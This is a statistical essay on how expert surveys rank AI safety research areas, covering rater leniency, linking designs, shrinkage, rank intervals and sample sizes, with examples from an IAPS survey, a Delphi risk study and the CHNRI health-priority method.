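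This works only if respondents know how much money an area has and take it into account. *ITN 201* warns that people often overlook investment from sources they know less well. This may have happened in the IAPS survey, where evaluation methodology has one of the highest tractability scores, 4.20. O'Brien and colleagues report that companies, non-profits and government institutes already work on evaluations, and that Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of AI agents alone. Perhaps the area can make good use of far more money, or perhaps respondents judged how easy the work is and ignored the existing budget. Organisers could largely avoid this ambiguity by showing respondents an estimate of each area's current spending before they rate it.

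## Can areas rated by different people be compared?

Rating the full IAPS list would have taken more than three hours, so respondents chose their own categories, averaging about two each. A specialist in tamper-proof hardware and a specialist in interpretability may have rated no areas in common. If the hardware specialists rate more strictly, hardware areas will rank lower even if the research is just as valuable.

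Raters can differ a great deal in strictness. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model*, a study of how a medical training programme chose its chief resident, five of the 55 raters gave all six candidates the top mark on every question they answered. Strictness also matters in research funding. *Erratum for Fang and Casadevall, Research Funding* (2016) cites an analysis by Johnson (2008) of 18,959 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and the 14,041 reviewers who scored them. Johnson estimated that reviewer bias affected about a quarter of the funding decisions.

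### Sharing out a long list

If everyone rates everything, a strict rater lowers every area's average by the same amount and the order doesn't change. Test researchers call this arrangement a fully crossed design. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* describes it as often infeasible when there are many examinees, and a list of 105 research areas has the same problem. Respondents would also have to guess about fields they have never worked in. Skipped ratings also make averages harder to compare. In the workshop on AI security projects, the average for the top-ranked deterrence strategy depends partly on who skipped it.

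Letting experts choose which areas they rate keeps the survey short and the answers informed. But the organisers lose control over how many people rate each area, which left 29 IAPS areas without a rank. They also can't tell whether an area scored well because it is valuable or because generous raters chose it.

Organisers can instead assign areas according to each person's expertise. O'Brien and colleagues could have done this using their invitees' publications, assigning more people to categories with few raters and asking some to rate a related category as well. However, organisers must then judge expertise themselves, often from papers that are several years old, and some people will drop out if they are given areas they didn't choose.

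When areas are assigned to raters at random, every area is equally likely to get generous raters. The best-known version is the balanced incomplete block design, in which every area gets the same number of ratings and every pair of areas appears together on the same number of lists. For example, seven people can cover seven areas by rating three each if their lists are ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF. Each area is on three lists, and each of the 21 pairs is on exactly one.

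A small survey has too few people for every pair of 105 areas to share a rater. There are 5,460 pairs, and a person who rates ten areas covers 45 of them, so the organisers would need at least 122 people to cover every pair once. IAPS had 53. Organisers don't need to cover every pair, though, as long as a chain of shared raters connects every area to every other. A more serious drawback is that random assignment could give our interpretability researcher tamper-evident seals to rate, and she would either guess or answer "I don't know".

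A compromise would probably suit AI safety best. Respondents could tick every category they feel able to judge, and the software could then assign them two or three of those categories at random, favouring categories with few ratings and combinations nobody has rated yet. Experts would still rate only categories they know, but they would no longer choose which of those to rate.

### Separating value from leniency

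Statisticians often describe the problem with a simple model:

rating = area's value + rater's leniency + random error.

*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) traces this approach to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who developed it for trials of crop treatments. Leniency is positive for generous raters and negative for strict ones.

Suppose rater P scores everything one point too high, rater Q scores everything one point too low, and neither makes random errors. P rates area A, Q rates area B, and both rate area C.

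| Area | True value | P's rating | Q's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | Not rated |
| B | 4 | Not rated | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Comparing only P's 4 for A with Q's 3 for B ranks A first, although B is better. P and Q both rated area C, and P gave it two points more than Q did, so we can convert Q's ratings to P's scale by adding two. B then gets a 5, which puts it ahead of A.

Without area C, nobody could make this correction. P's 4 and Q's 3 could equally mean that P is generous and B is better, or that both raters have the same standards and A is better. We could add any number to the value of A and subtract it from P's leniency, and the model would still predict the same ratings.

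Even with area C, we learn only the *difference* in leniency between the two raters. P might be two points too generous and Q exactly right. MacKay and colleagues deal with this by assuming that leniency averages zero across all raters, which in this example gives A a 3 and B a 4, their true values. If both raters were more generous than that, every value would be too high by the same amount, but the ranking would stay the same.

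C is a linking area, and a large survey needs enough such areas to connect all the raters. MacKay and colleagues prove that the model has a single solution only if the network of raters and areas is connected, meaning we can get from any area to any other by moving between people and the areas they rated. If the network splits into two parts, we can compare areas within each part but not between them.

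### How strong the links must be

A correction also adds noise. The uncorrected comparison of A and B contains two random errors, one in each rating, but the corrected comparison contains four, because it also uses both raters' scores for C. If Q had carelessly given C a 4, the gap between the raters would have looked like one point and A and B would have tied.

More linking areas reduce this noise. If leniency is unrelated to which areas people rate, correcting a comparison between two raters improves it on average only when

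variance of leniency > variance of random error ÷ number of linking areas.

Adjusting for leniency therefore helps only if the standard deviation of leniency is larger than that of random error when there is one linking area, or more than half as large when there are four. Organisers with very few linking areas may do better not to adjust the ratings.

Comparisons between raters are also weak when they depend on a long chain of shared areas. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 people each rated four music samples, two of which they shared with the previous rater and two with the next. The last rater shared two samples with the first, which closed the ring. This design connects 198 samples with only four per person. But suppose a survey used the same ring, each person rated each of their four areas once, and each rating had a typical random error of half a point.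 The estimated difference in leniency would have a standard error of about half a point between neighbours and about 2.5 points between people on opposite sides of the ring, which is too large to be useful on a five-point scale.

Even a large dataset can split into groups of raters who cannot be compared across groups. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a British examination for doctors. The full data were connected, as were three different sets of three sittings. But the eighth and ninth sittings alone split into 19 separate groups, and examiners in one group could not be compared with those in another. The first and ninth sittings together were connected, so connection did not depend only on the number of sittings.

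Organisers can prevent this by planning the overlaps. According to *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, each examinee needs at least two raters, and the combinations of raters must change several times during the examination. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes one way to do this, using an algorithm that lists all possible pairs of raters and gives each pair something to assess. A research survey could use the same procedure, as long as raters are only given areas they know.

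### Areas that everyone rates

The most direct way to create links is to have all respondents rate a few shared areas. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* studied a version of this in medical exams, where examiners who had seen different students also scored the same videos. Adjusting the students' scores using three videos gave almost the same results as using four. Adjustments based on two videos had an average correlation of 0.85 with those based on four, and one video did worse. The results also depended on which videos were used.

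Four shared areas would have added about eight minutes to the IAPS survey, but it is difficult to find four that everyone can judge. MacKay and colleagues warn that calibrating assessors on a common set does not work well when the subject is broader than any one assessor's expertise. A hardware engineer's rating of decision theory, for example, may reflect unfamiliarity more than strictness. Organisers could choose widely known subjects, such as defending models against prompts designed to get round their safeguards. They could also ask everyone to rate short descriptions of imaginary projects with stated results, such as halving the success rate of these attacks. Respondents would then need no inside knowledge of a field, though they might still disagree about how important the result is.

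The shared areas should also vary in quality. If everyone gives them all a 5, they can't show who is generous.

### Methods of correction

Once there are enough links, organisers can choose among several methods. A common shortcut, which needs no links, is to subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. This assumes that everyone received equally good areas. Someone who rated ten excellent areas would look generous, and the shortcut would wrongly mark those areas down.

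Fisher's method avoids this mistake by comparing people only through the areas they share. It finds the area values and assessor leniencies that best fit the actual ratings. MacKay and colleagues extend it by asking assessors how uncertain they are about each score and weighting the score by one divided by the square of that uncertainty. A score with an uncertainty of 5 points therefore counts four times as much as one with an uncertainty of 10.

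The first test used simulated data, with 15 assessors and 3,000 objects scored out of 100. With two assessors per object, simple averages were off by about ten points. Averaging needed more than six assessors per object to bring the error down to six points, whereas Fisher's method needed two or three. Weighting by confidence reduced the error by about one more point. But with two assessors per object, each simulated assessor scored 400 objects, which makes leniency easy to estimate. An IAPS respondent rated about ten areas, so the benefit over simple averages would be much smaller.

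Their second test was closer to a research survey. It used data adapted from a university competition in which 11 assessors scored 43 grant proposals, with two assessors per proposal and about eight proposals per assessor. The panel had funded the ten proposals with the highest average scores. Only six of those ten stayed in the top ten under Fisher's method, and only five under the confidence-weighted method. The two corrected top-ten lists had eight proposals in common. The assessors' estimated leniency ranged from −25 to +18 points under the confidence-weighted method.

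Nobody knows the proposals' true values, so we can't conclude that the panel funded the wrong ones. When MacKay and colleagues compared how well the data supported each method, simple averaging came out slightly ahead, but by too little to show which method was better. Even after correction, the values had a typical uncertainty of about eight points, and only the top three proposals were reasonably sure of a place in the top ten. No formula could make up for having so few shared proposals, and the team concluded that the competition had needed a better design from the start.

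Mixed models, a common statistical tool, correct for only part of the apparent difference in leniency because they treat each person's leniency as a draw from a range of typical values. Suppose the standard deviation is half a point for leniency and one point for random error, and that the other raters' average is accurate. If someone's ratings average one point above the others' for the same areas, a mixed model would attribute about 0.7 points to leniency when the person has rated ten shared areas, but only 0.3 when they have rated two. Partial correction suits small surveys because it avoids large adjustments based on one or two ratings.

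A basic mixed model assumes that raters' leniency is unrelated to which areas they rate. Random assignment makes this true, apart from chance differences, but it may not hold when people choose their own areas. If everyone who works on hardware is strict, and hardly anyone else rates hardware, much of their strictness will appear in the model's estimates as a lower value for hardware research. The model will also produce a ranking when the areas have no raters in common, so organisers must check for shared raters separately.

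Many-facet Rasch models, named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, were designed for answers on a fixed set of steps. For each pair of neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model calculates the odds of choosing the higher one:

log(odds) = area's value + rater's leniency − difficulty of that step.

The steps between neighbouring marks need not be equally far apart, which suits Likert scales. In the chief resident study, the strictest and most lenient raters were 4.43 log-odds units apart. So for the same candidate and question, the most lenient rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring marks were about 84 times the strictest rater's.

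Rasch models also handle the ends of the scale better. Suppose the true value of area C were 5. P would want to give it a 6 but could only give a 5, while Q would give it a 4. The gap between P and Q would look like one point instead of two, and the simple correction would leave A and B tied. A Rasch model allows for the possibility that a generous person's 5 may stand for something higher. But the basic model still assumes that the difficulty of each step is the same for everyone, and, like Fisher's method, it needs a connected network.

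### When raters differ by more than a constant

All these methods can fail when people use the scale in fundamentally different ways. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of two reviewers, one moderate and one extreme, who score from 0 to 1. The moderate reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 mean the same as the extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9, so no single constant can convert one scale into the other.

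Computer science conferences have to compare papers rated by different people, because each reviewer sees only a few of the submissions. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of ICML in 2012, who tried correcting for differences between reviewers and "generally found it significantly harmful". They point out that real differences between reviewers are often too complicated for simple models, and that there may be too few ratings to estimate each reviewer's habits.

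One response is to ignore the scores and use only each person's ranking of the areas. This works however each person uses the scale, as long as they give better areas higher scores. In our example, P ranked C above A, and Q ranked B equal to C, so B must be better than A.

But the order is often not enough to compare two areas. If Q had put C above B, we would know only that C is better than both A and B. A linking area is most useful when its value lies between those of the areas we want to compare. We cannot combine rankings from people who each know a single field into a ranking of all the fields, because nobody has compared areas from different fields.

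Wang and Shah show that scores contain some useful information even in the worst case, provided that areas are assigned to raters at random. In the earlier example, suppose P and Q are each randomly assigned one of the areas A and B. If P gets B and Q gets A, the scores are 5 and 2, so the better area, B, scores three points higher. If P gets A and Q gets B, the scores are 4 and 3, so the worse area scores one point higher. Someone who always picks the higher score will be right half the time. But the gap is wider when the higher score is correct, and this holds for any two raters who give better areas higher scores.

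They therefore propose picking the higher-scoring area with a probability that grows with the gap. One of their formulas is

probability = (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap)) ÷ 2.

This gives 87.5% for a gap of three and 75% for a gap of one. The method is right 87.5% of the time in one case and 25% in the other, or about 56% overall. A foundation is unlikely to award grants by a random procedure for an advantage of six percentage points, and when raters are well calibrated, the method does worse than picking the higher score. The result is more useful as an argument for assigning raters to areas at random, because the advantage disappears if people choose their own areas.

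Adding more raters does not necessarily solve the problem either. Wang and Shah prove that when separate groups rate two items, comparing the groups' averages can be no better than guessing, however large the groups are. A single rater with an enormous bias can cause this, because the item that person rates will always have the higher average. A five-point scale limits how far one person can shift an average, so this problem is less severe for the IAPS survey. The greater concern there is that whole fields may have different standards.

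### The missing links in the IAPS survey

In the IAPS survey, only people who chose more than one category link the categories together. If all 53 respondents had chosen exactly two, they could have linked at most 53 of the 190 possible pairs. The true number was probably lower, because people tend to combine neighbouring subjects, such as evaluation methods and tests of specific dangers.

For example, the three ranked areas in domain-specific evaluation have an average importance of 4.64, while the four areas in the general theory of deep learning average 2.33. If none of the people who rated these areas rated anything else, we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the evaluation areas are more valuable or their raters more generous. Subtracting each person's average would make the two categories equal, which would be as arbitrary as taking the ratings at face value.

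We can still check how large a difference in leniency would change the ranking. If the raters of domain-specific evaluation were a quarter of a point too generous on both questions, correcting for this would move CBRN evaluations from 2nd place to 7th, tests for deception from 3rd to joint 8th, and cyber evaluations from 5th to joint 14th. Some results at the bottom are more robust. If the raters of deep learning theory were a full point too strict on both questions, the correction would raise the last-placed area only from 76th to 67th, though it would raise the theoretical foundations of deep learning from 68th to 22nd.

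MacKay and colleagues describe a similar problem in Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which separate panels graded research in different subjects, and there is evidence that they applied different standards. The organisers said comparisons between panels were not justified, but some universities still used them to decide how much funding to give each department. A funder who uses the IAPS ranking to choose between hardware security and interpretability takes a similar risk. Comparisons within a category are safer, because mostly the same people rated all of its areas.

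O'Brien and colleagues could check how serious the problem is by counting, for each pair of categories, the people who rated areas in both. They told respondents that they planned to publish aggregated and anonymised results, and they could report these counts without releasing anyone's answers. If these shared raters link all the categories, directly or through other categories, they could also publish a second ranking from a mixed model or a Rasch model next to the original. Readers could then be more confident in the positions of areas that rank about the same in both.

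Even a connected network could mislead, because the people who link categories may judge their main field differently from their second one. Suppose every expert adds one point to areas in their own field, and one interpretability researcher also rates hardware security. She will agree with her colleagues about interpretability but rate hardware security one point lower than its specialists do. The correction will then lower hardware security's scores by a point, as if its specialists were more generous raters. The original averages would have been fair, because both fields received the same bonus. Organisers can check for this problem by asking respondents which of their categories is their main field.

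### A risk that ranked 8th and 20th

Pairs of risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had many more raters in common, at least 30 on average. In the IAPS survey, a pair of areas had about 0.5 raters in common on average, and most of this overlap was between areas in the same category. The Delphi study therefore has enough overlap to test whether rater leniency affected its severity ranking, although people still chose which risks to rate.

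Their study also allows a comparison between specialists and the whole panel. All 272 experts saw all 24 risks when they chose up to three that most concerned them. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on AI systems and misplaced trust in them during emergencies, ranked 8th among these top concerns. It ranked only 20th for severity, which was rated by the 111 people who claimed expertise on it. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top of both lists, as did power centralisation.

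Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may have been more salient to them, or that experts gave weight to concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation is plausible because the definition of overreliance mentions weaker social ties and loss of autonomy, but neither is among the ten kinds of harm on the scale. An expert who was very worried about these effects would have had no obvious place to record them.

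The question changed as well as the raters, so the gap of 12 places doesn't measure the effect of using specialists. The two rankings also combine opinions differently. A risk can rank high among top concerns if a minority feels strongly about it, even if everyone else considers it minor. "Weapons and cyberattacks" came first although only 26.8% of experts chose it. The severity ranking is based on an average, so people who consider a risk minor lower its score.

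A fairer comparison would use a single question. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. If the files link each person's expertise to their top concerns, other researchers could compare how often the 111 specialists and the remaining 161 experts chose overreliance. Organisers of a future survey could also ask a random sample of the whole panel to rate the severity of a few risks outside their expertise, on the same scale as the specialists. Those ratings would show how far specialists differ from everyone else and link people who would otherwise rate no risks in common.

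## How many experts must rate each area?

Even if all raters used the scale the same way, an area's score would depend on which experts happened to reply. Research on emergence, for example, came first in the IAPS ranking with only three importance ratings, all 5s. If one rater had answered 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 instead of 21.25, and the area would have ranked third. If that rater had answered 3, it would have ranked sixth.

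### The margin of error

Statisticians measure this kind of luck with the standard error, the typical gap between a small group's mean and the mean of everyone who could have answered:

standard error = standard deviation of the ratings ÷ √(number of raters).

If four experts rate an area and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the mean is half a point. To get a range that should contain the true mean in 95% of surveys, we multiply the standard error by a factor from Student's t-distribution. This factor is about 2 for large groups but 3.18 for four raters, because four ratings also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The mean is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way, on a scale only four points long.

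A standard deviation of one point is plausible for the IAPS survey. O'Brien and colleagues published variances, averaged over the two questions, for the areas with the most and least agreement. These correspond to standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1.7.

The three ratings for the importance of emergence are identical, so their standard deviation is zero and the formula gives an interval with no width, which understates the uncertainty. Organisers can avoid this by estimating a single standard deviation from all the areas together. The factor then stays close to 2, and if the standard deviation is one point, the margin is about 1.1 points for three raters and 1.0 for four.

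Very small fields are a partial exception. If only 12 people work on a topic and three of them reply, a quarter of the field has answered, so the standard error is about 13% smaller than the formula gives. This reduction applies only if the organisers want to know what those 12 specialists think, rather than what a wider group would think if it knew the topic equally well.

### Small groups at both ends of the ranking

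In the IAPS ranking, 13 of the 20 areas in the top ten and bottom ten had four or fewer importance ratings, compared with 16 of the 56 areas in between.

Chance alone would produce a pattern like this. If all areas were equally important and ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the mean of four ratings would be at least half a point too high about 16% of the time, compared with about 2% for the mean of 16 ratings. Means would be too low just as often. Areas with few raters therefore tend to end up at the top or bottom of the ranking, with the areas that have many raters in between.

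But the 13 cases are not all independent. Four are the areas on the general theory of deep learning, which probably had the same three raters. Those three may have had a low opinion of the whole subject, and a larger group might have agreed with them.

### Shrinkage

A standard remedy is to move each mean towards the overall mean, and to move it further when it comes from fewer people. Statisticians call this shrinkage. One common formula is

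adjusted mean = overall mean + (*n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)) × (area's mean − overall mean),

where *n* is the number of raters. The constant *k* is the variance among raters of the same area divided by the variance of the areas' true means. The more raters disagree, or the more alike the areas really are, the less weight a single area's ratings deserve.

We can estimate *k* roughly from the published table. The 76 importance means have a variance of 0.435. If ratings of the same area have a variance of 1, sampling error accounts for about 0.185 of that, which leaves 0.25 for real differences between areas. So *k* is about 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, and the estimate for an area with four raters moves halfway to the overall mean of 3.82.

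| Area | Importance ratings | Published mean | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling | 3 | 5.00 | 4.33 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.41 |
| Unmeasured or hidden abilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.26 |
| Control theory applications | 11 | 3.09 | 3.29 |
| Optimisation and loss landscapes | 3 | 2.00 | 3.04 |

The tractability scores are less reliable. Their means have a variance of only about 0.24, and sampling error would account for 0.19 of it. On these assumptions, almost four-fifths of the variation in tractability between areas is noise, compared with about two-fifths for importance. If the standard deviation among raters is 0.8 instead of 1, the shares fall to about a half and a quarter. Either way, funders have more reason to trust the importance scores than the tractability scores, although the promise score weights them equally.

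If we shrink both means before multiplying them, monitoring of LLM agents comes first, hidden abilities second and emergence third, whichever of the two standard deviations we use. Emergence is still a good candidate for funding, but there is no longer a case for ranking it first.

Shrinkage makes an exceptional area with only three raters look more ordinary than it is. Organisers could instead shrink each area towards the average of its category rather than of the whole list, which would make sense if areas in a category tend to be about equally valuable. Shrinking towards the category average would leave deep learning theory near the bottom.

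### Rank intervals

Most readers look at the rank rather than the score, so organisers should report the uncertainty in ranks too. The usual method is the bootstrap. A computer draws 53 respondents at random from the 53 who took part, putting each one back before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each person's answers together, recalculates the whole ranking and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. An area's 95% rank interval is the range covering the middle 95% of its ranks, for example 4th to 40th.

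Outsiders cannot do this for the IAPS survey without the individual answers, but a rough calculation shows how wide some intervals would be. Control mechanisms for untrusted models had four raters and ranked 15th with a promise score of 17.00. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point and the errors in the two means are independent, that score has a standard error of about 2.9. Moving it one standard error up or down, with all other scores fixed, would put the area anywhere from 4th to 34th. Hidden abilities had 16 raters and low published variances, so its standard error is about 0.8 and the same calculation gives a range from 5th to 10th. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide in score, and wider still in rank because the other areas' scores are uncertain too.

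The bootstrap works badly for areas with few raters, where it is most needed. If an area's only ratings are three 5s, resampling them will always give a mean of 5. And if all the survey's respondents are resampled, about 5% of the resamples will include none of that area's three raters. In about 42%, the area will have fewer than the three ratings that O'Brien and colleagues required for inclusion, so whether such an area is ranked at all depends partly on luck.

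### Agreement near the top of the scale

We can calculate how little room for disagreement a high mean leaves. For any answer *x* from 1 to 5, the product (*x* − 1)(5 − *x*) cannot be negative. Averaging this product over all raters shows that, if their mean is *m*,

variance ≤ (*m* − 1)(5 − *m*).

The ratings reach this limit when everyone answers either 1 or 5. The limit is 4 for a mean of 3, but 1.75 for a mean of 4.5, and zero for a mean of 5. (Published variances usually include a correction for small samples, which multiplies both the variance and its limit by *n* ÷ (*n* − 1).)

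A fairer measure of agreement divides the variance by its limit. The importance ratings for monitoring of LLM agents have a variance of 0.50, which is 36% of the limit for nine raters and a mean of 4.67. For verifiable AI architectures, the most disputed area, the figure is 76%. The raw variances for the two areas differ by a factor of about five, but these shares differ by a factor of only two. Even by this stricter measure, the experts agree closely on the tractability of hidden abilities. Those ratings have a variance of 0.20, the lowest possible for whole-number answers with that mean, and the limit is 2.60.

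Emergence, the top-ranked area, is not among the five areas with the most agreement, even though its three importance ratings were identical. The team may have excluded areas with very few raters, since every area on its lists of agreement and disagreement has at least five. If it didn't exclude them, the four tractability ratings for Emergence must have been 5, 5, 5 and 2, because any other combination with a mean of 4.25 would have put it on the agreement list. One of the four raters would then have disagreed that an extra $10 million would bring significant progress on Emergence.

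### The CHNRI method

Health researchers have studied these questions for longer, mostly with the CHNRI method. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, counts more than 200 published exercises that used the method or a modified version. Rudan led the work that created the method, so the review is a good source on how it works but not an impartial assessment of how well it works.

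A small management team and the funders first define the context: the health problem, the people affected, how much risk is acceptable, and the time frame, usually ten years. The team then asks experts to propose research ideas, merges the duplicates, and draws up a list of up to about 200. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed the method's first 50 applications. More than 3,000 experts had submitted about 10,000 ideas, just over half of them redundant, and the average exercise ended up with 86 ideas and 48 scorers.

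Scorers judge each idea against every criterion. The five standard criteria ask whether

- researchers can answer the question, and do so ethically
- the answer is likely to lead to an effective intervention
- health services could deliver the intervention at an affordable cost
- it could greatly reduce the burden of disease
- it would reach the most vulnerable groups

"Yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5. Scorers leave the answer blank if they don't know enough to judge. The score for a criterion is the average of the non-blank answers, multiplied by 100. If six people say yes, two say no, one is unsure and one leaves a blank, the score is 6.5 ÷ 9 × 100, or about 72. The overall score is the average across the criteria. Outside groups can give some criteria more weight, but only 13 of the first 50 exercises involved such groups.

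This procedure collects coarser answers than the IAPS survey but more of them, because a scorer who judges an idea on five criteria contributes five answers to its score instead of two. The experts also write the list of ideas themselves, which should leave fewer gaps in it.

Recent exercises report bootstrapped 95% intervals for the scores and a new measure of agreement. The original measure was the share of scorers who gave the most common answer. The new one is the exponential of negative entropy,

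agreement = exp(Σ *p* ln *p*),

where *p* is the share of scorers who gave each answer. If half say yes and half say no, both measures equal 0.5. If half say yes, a quarter say no and a quarter are unsure, the original measure is still 0.5 but the new one falls to 0.35. It would suit a five-point scale less well, because it ignores the order of the answers. An even split between 4s and 5s would count as the same level of agreement as an even split between 1s and 5s.

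### How quickly a ranking settles

The best-known evidence on how many experts are needed comes from Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. They used data from 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. From these experts they drew random samples of 15 to 90 people with replacement, 1,000 times for each size, and checked how many of each sample's top 20 ideas were also in the top 20 for all 91 experts.

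With 15 scorers, the median overlap was 12 out of 20, compared with about two expected by chance. It rose to 15 with 55 scorers, but only to 16 with 90. Across all 205 ideas, the median rank correlation with the full group reached 0.95 at 45 scorers. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that 45 to 55 experts are enough for a highly reproducible result.

That is encouraging, but "reproducible" here means that 15 of the top 20 stay the same, so a quarter can still change. The paper describes this threshold as arbitrary. The test also compares each sample with the full group it came from. Two separate panels of 55 would probably agree less, because chance would affect both lists.

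Resampling also cannot show what the people who declined to take part would have said. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict the effect of low response rates or self-selection. In their survey, the top 20s of the 53 scorers based in high-income countries and the 38 based in poorer ones had only eight ideas in common. The median overall score was 57 in the first group and 72 in the second. Recruiting another 50 people from rich countries would have made the ranking more stable without bringing it closer to the views of the other group.

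Resampling can mislead because it adds no information about what anyone outside the original panel would say. In *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005) resampled the answers of 23 experts to create samples of 1,000 and 2,000. They took the similarity between these samples' results and those of the original 23 as a sign of stability, though all the answers came from the same 23 people.

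Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) ran a better independent test in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*. They used the first rounds of three large health surveys, in which 175, 333 and 553 participants rated 22, 77 and 88 items respectively on nine- or ten-point scales. For each sample size, they calculated the share of items whose median exactly matched the full group's. This share averaged 68% with 20 people, 76% with 40 and 81% with 60. In one survey, it took 80 people to reach 80%. Doubling the sample from 80 to 160 added only three percentage points.

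Rudan describes the figure of 45 to 55 as "recently replicated" by this team, and writes that adding even hundreds of knowledgeable scorers beyond that point would not change the ranking by a statistically significant amount. Neither study supports a claim that strong. Yoshida and colleagues had only 91 scorers and did not test for significant differences, while Manyara and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 participants and measured medians, not ranks. Both studies do show diminishing returns, with most of the benefit coming from the first few dozen people.

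### Are groups accurate?

A stable answer can still be wrong. In another paper in the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016) tested accuracy by asking second-year medical students questions with known numerical answers. Groups of about 170 students answered ten questions each on first-year medicine, general knowledge and astronomy, with 30 seconds per question.

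The group's median was more accurate than most individuals. It ranked 35th out of 168 in medicine, 21st out of 176 in general knowledge and 12th out of 171 in astronomy. The mean ranked 127th, 164th and 164th in the same fields because a few wild guesses dominated it. For example, the paper gives the number of human genes as 23,000, but the median estimate was 38,000 and the mean was more than a billion.

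The group's median ranked high in astronomy because most individuals made even larger errors somewhere in the ten questions, so the rank is not evidence that the group knew any astronomy. Its median for the distance to Sirius was 6,900 light years, and the true distance is nine. Expertise did not always help either, since the median for the number of bases in the human genome, a first-year topic, was about 23 million instead of 3 billion. Rudan and colleagues' own data therefore contradict their conclusion that a group with expertise "should always be very close to the true value".

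Rudan and colleagues also tested the CHNRI answer format by asking 122 students which celebrity was older in each of 20 pairs. When everyone had to choose, the majority was right on 18 pairs. When students could answer "not sure" or leave a blank, the group was right on 19. The additional pair was Dustin Hoffman and Robert De Niro, where the share of correct answers rose from 44% to 52%. Rudan and colleagues accept that this could be chance. The result is at best weak support for the "I don't know" option in the IAPS survey, though there are other good reasons to offer one.

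Extreme guesses are much less of a problem on a five-point scale, because the scale limits how high or low an answer can be. The mean is therefore a reasonable choice for the IAPS survey. Medians would also produce too many ties to rank 76 areas.

Research cited by Rudan and colleagues also supports using small panels, since as few as five selected top performers did about as well as larger groups. But organisers can select top performers only if they know who has been right before. O'Brien and colleagues selected people for their publications rather than for past accuracy.

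### Do these numbers apply to AI safety surveys?

The standard of 45 to 55 respondents is also roughly the number of ratings each item should receive, because CHNRI organisers ask scorers to judge the whole list, and Manyara and colleagues excluded anyone who had not rated every item. The IAPS survey had 53 respondents, but its items received an average of only 5.2 ratings each, well below that standard.

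The table shows how many people would need to respond, and how many organisers would need to invite, to get more ratings for each of 105 areas. It assumes that organisers could spread ratings evenly across the areas and that, as in the IAPS survey, each person would rate an average of 10.3 areas and 10.3% of those invited would reply. The margin is half the width of a 95% t-interval, assuming that ratings have a standard deviation of one point.

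| Ratings per area | Margin for one mean | Respondents | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5 | 31 | 300 |
| 5 | ±1.2 | 51 | 500 |
| 10 | ±0.7 | 102 | 1,000 |
| 15 | ±0.6 | 153 | 1,500 |
| 30 | ±0.4 | 306 | 3,000 |
| 50 | ±0.3 | 510 | 4,900 |

The right number also depends on how much the areas really differ. With *n* ratings per area, real differences make up *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*) of the variation in the means, so the estimate of *k* gives a rough answer. For that share to reach 80%, organisers need four times *k* ratings per area. For importance, this is about 16 ratings if the standard deviation is one point and about eight if it is 0.8. For tractability, it is about 76 and 21 respectively. These figures rest on a guess about how much raters disagree, which O'Brien and colleagues could replace with the true value from their data.

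Fifteen to 20 ratings per area would be a sensible target for a survey meant to identify a group of strong areas, but they would be too few to rank areas with similar mean ratings. To detect a true difference of half a point between two means four times out of five, a survey needs about 63 raters per area, again assuming a standard deviation of one point.

If organisers cannot recruit 150 people, they can shorten the list. The 546 assessments in the IAPS survey would have been enough for about 15 ratings of each of 36 areas. Organisers can also run the survey in two stages, with respondents rating broad categories first and specialists then rating the areas within the highest-rated categories. If each of the 53 IAPS respondents had first rated ten of the 20 categories, each category would have had about 26 ratings. The two-stage method could miss an excellent area in a category with a mediocre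 rating.

### What a minimum number of raters does

The IAPS minimum of three ratings on both questions removes the least reliable scores but still lets in a great deal of noise. Higher thresholds would have changed the result completely:

| Minimum ratings on both questions | Areas ranked | Left from the original top ten | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76 | 10 | Emergence |
| 4 | 67 | 8 | Evaluations of deception and related abilities |
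| 5 | 42 | 4 | Monitoring of LLM agents |
| 10 | 13 | 1 | Unmeasured or hidden abilities |

Requiring at least ten experts per area would have left areas from only three of the 20 categories. The resulting ranking would be more reliable, but of little use to a funder who wants to compare the whole field.

Any threshold also treats areas that barely meet it the same as areas that far exceed it. With a minimum of three ratings, an area with three appears in the table alongside one with 16, while an area with two is left out. In the IAPS survey, this rule removed whole subjects, such as privacy, so a funder who works down the list will not come across them.

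Shrinkage makes the cutoff unnecessary. If only two experts rated an area and both gave it 5 for importance, its adjusted mean would be 4.22, slightly above the 4.19 for CBRN evaluations, which ranked second in the published list. That result would be a better reason to ask more experts about the area than to fund it. An area with no ratings would get the overall mean and the widest possible interval, showing that its rank is unknown.

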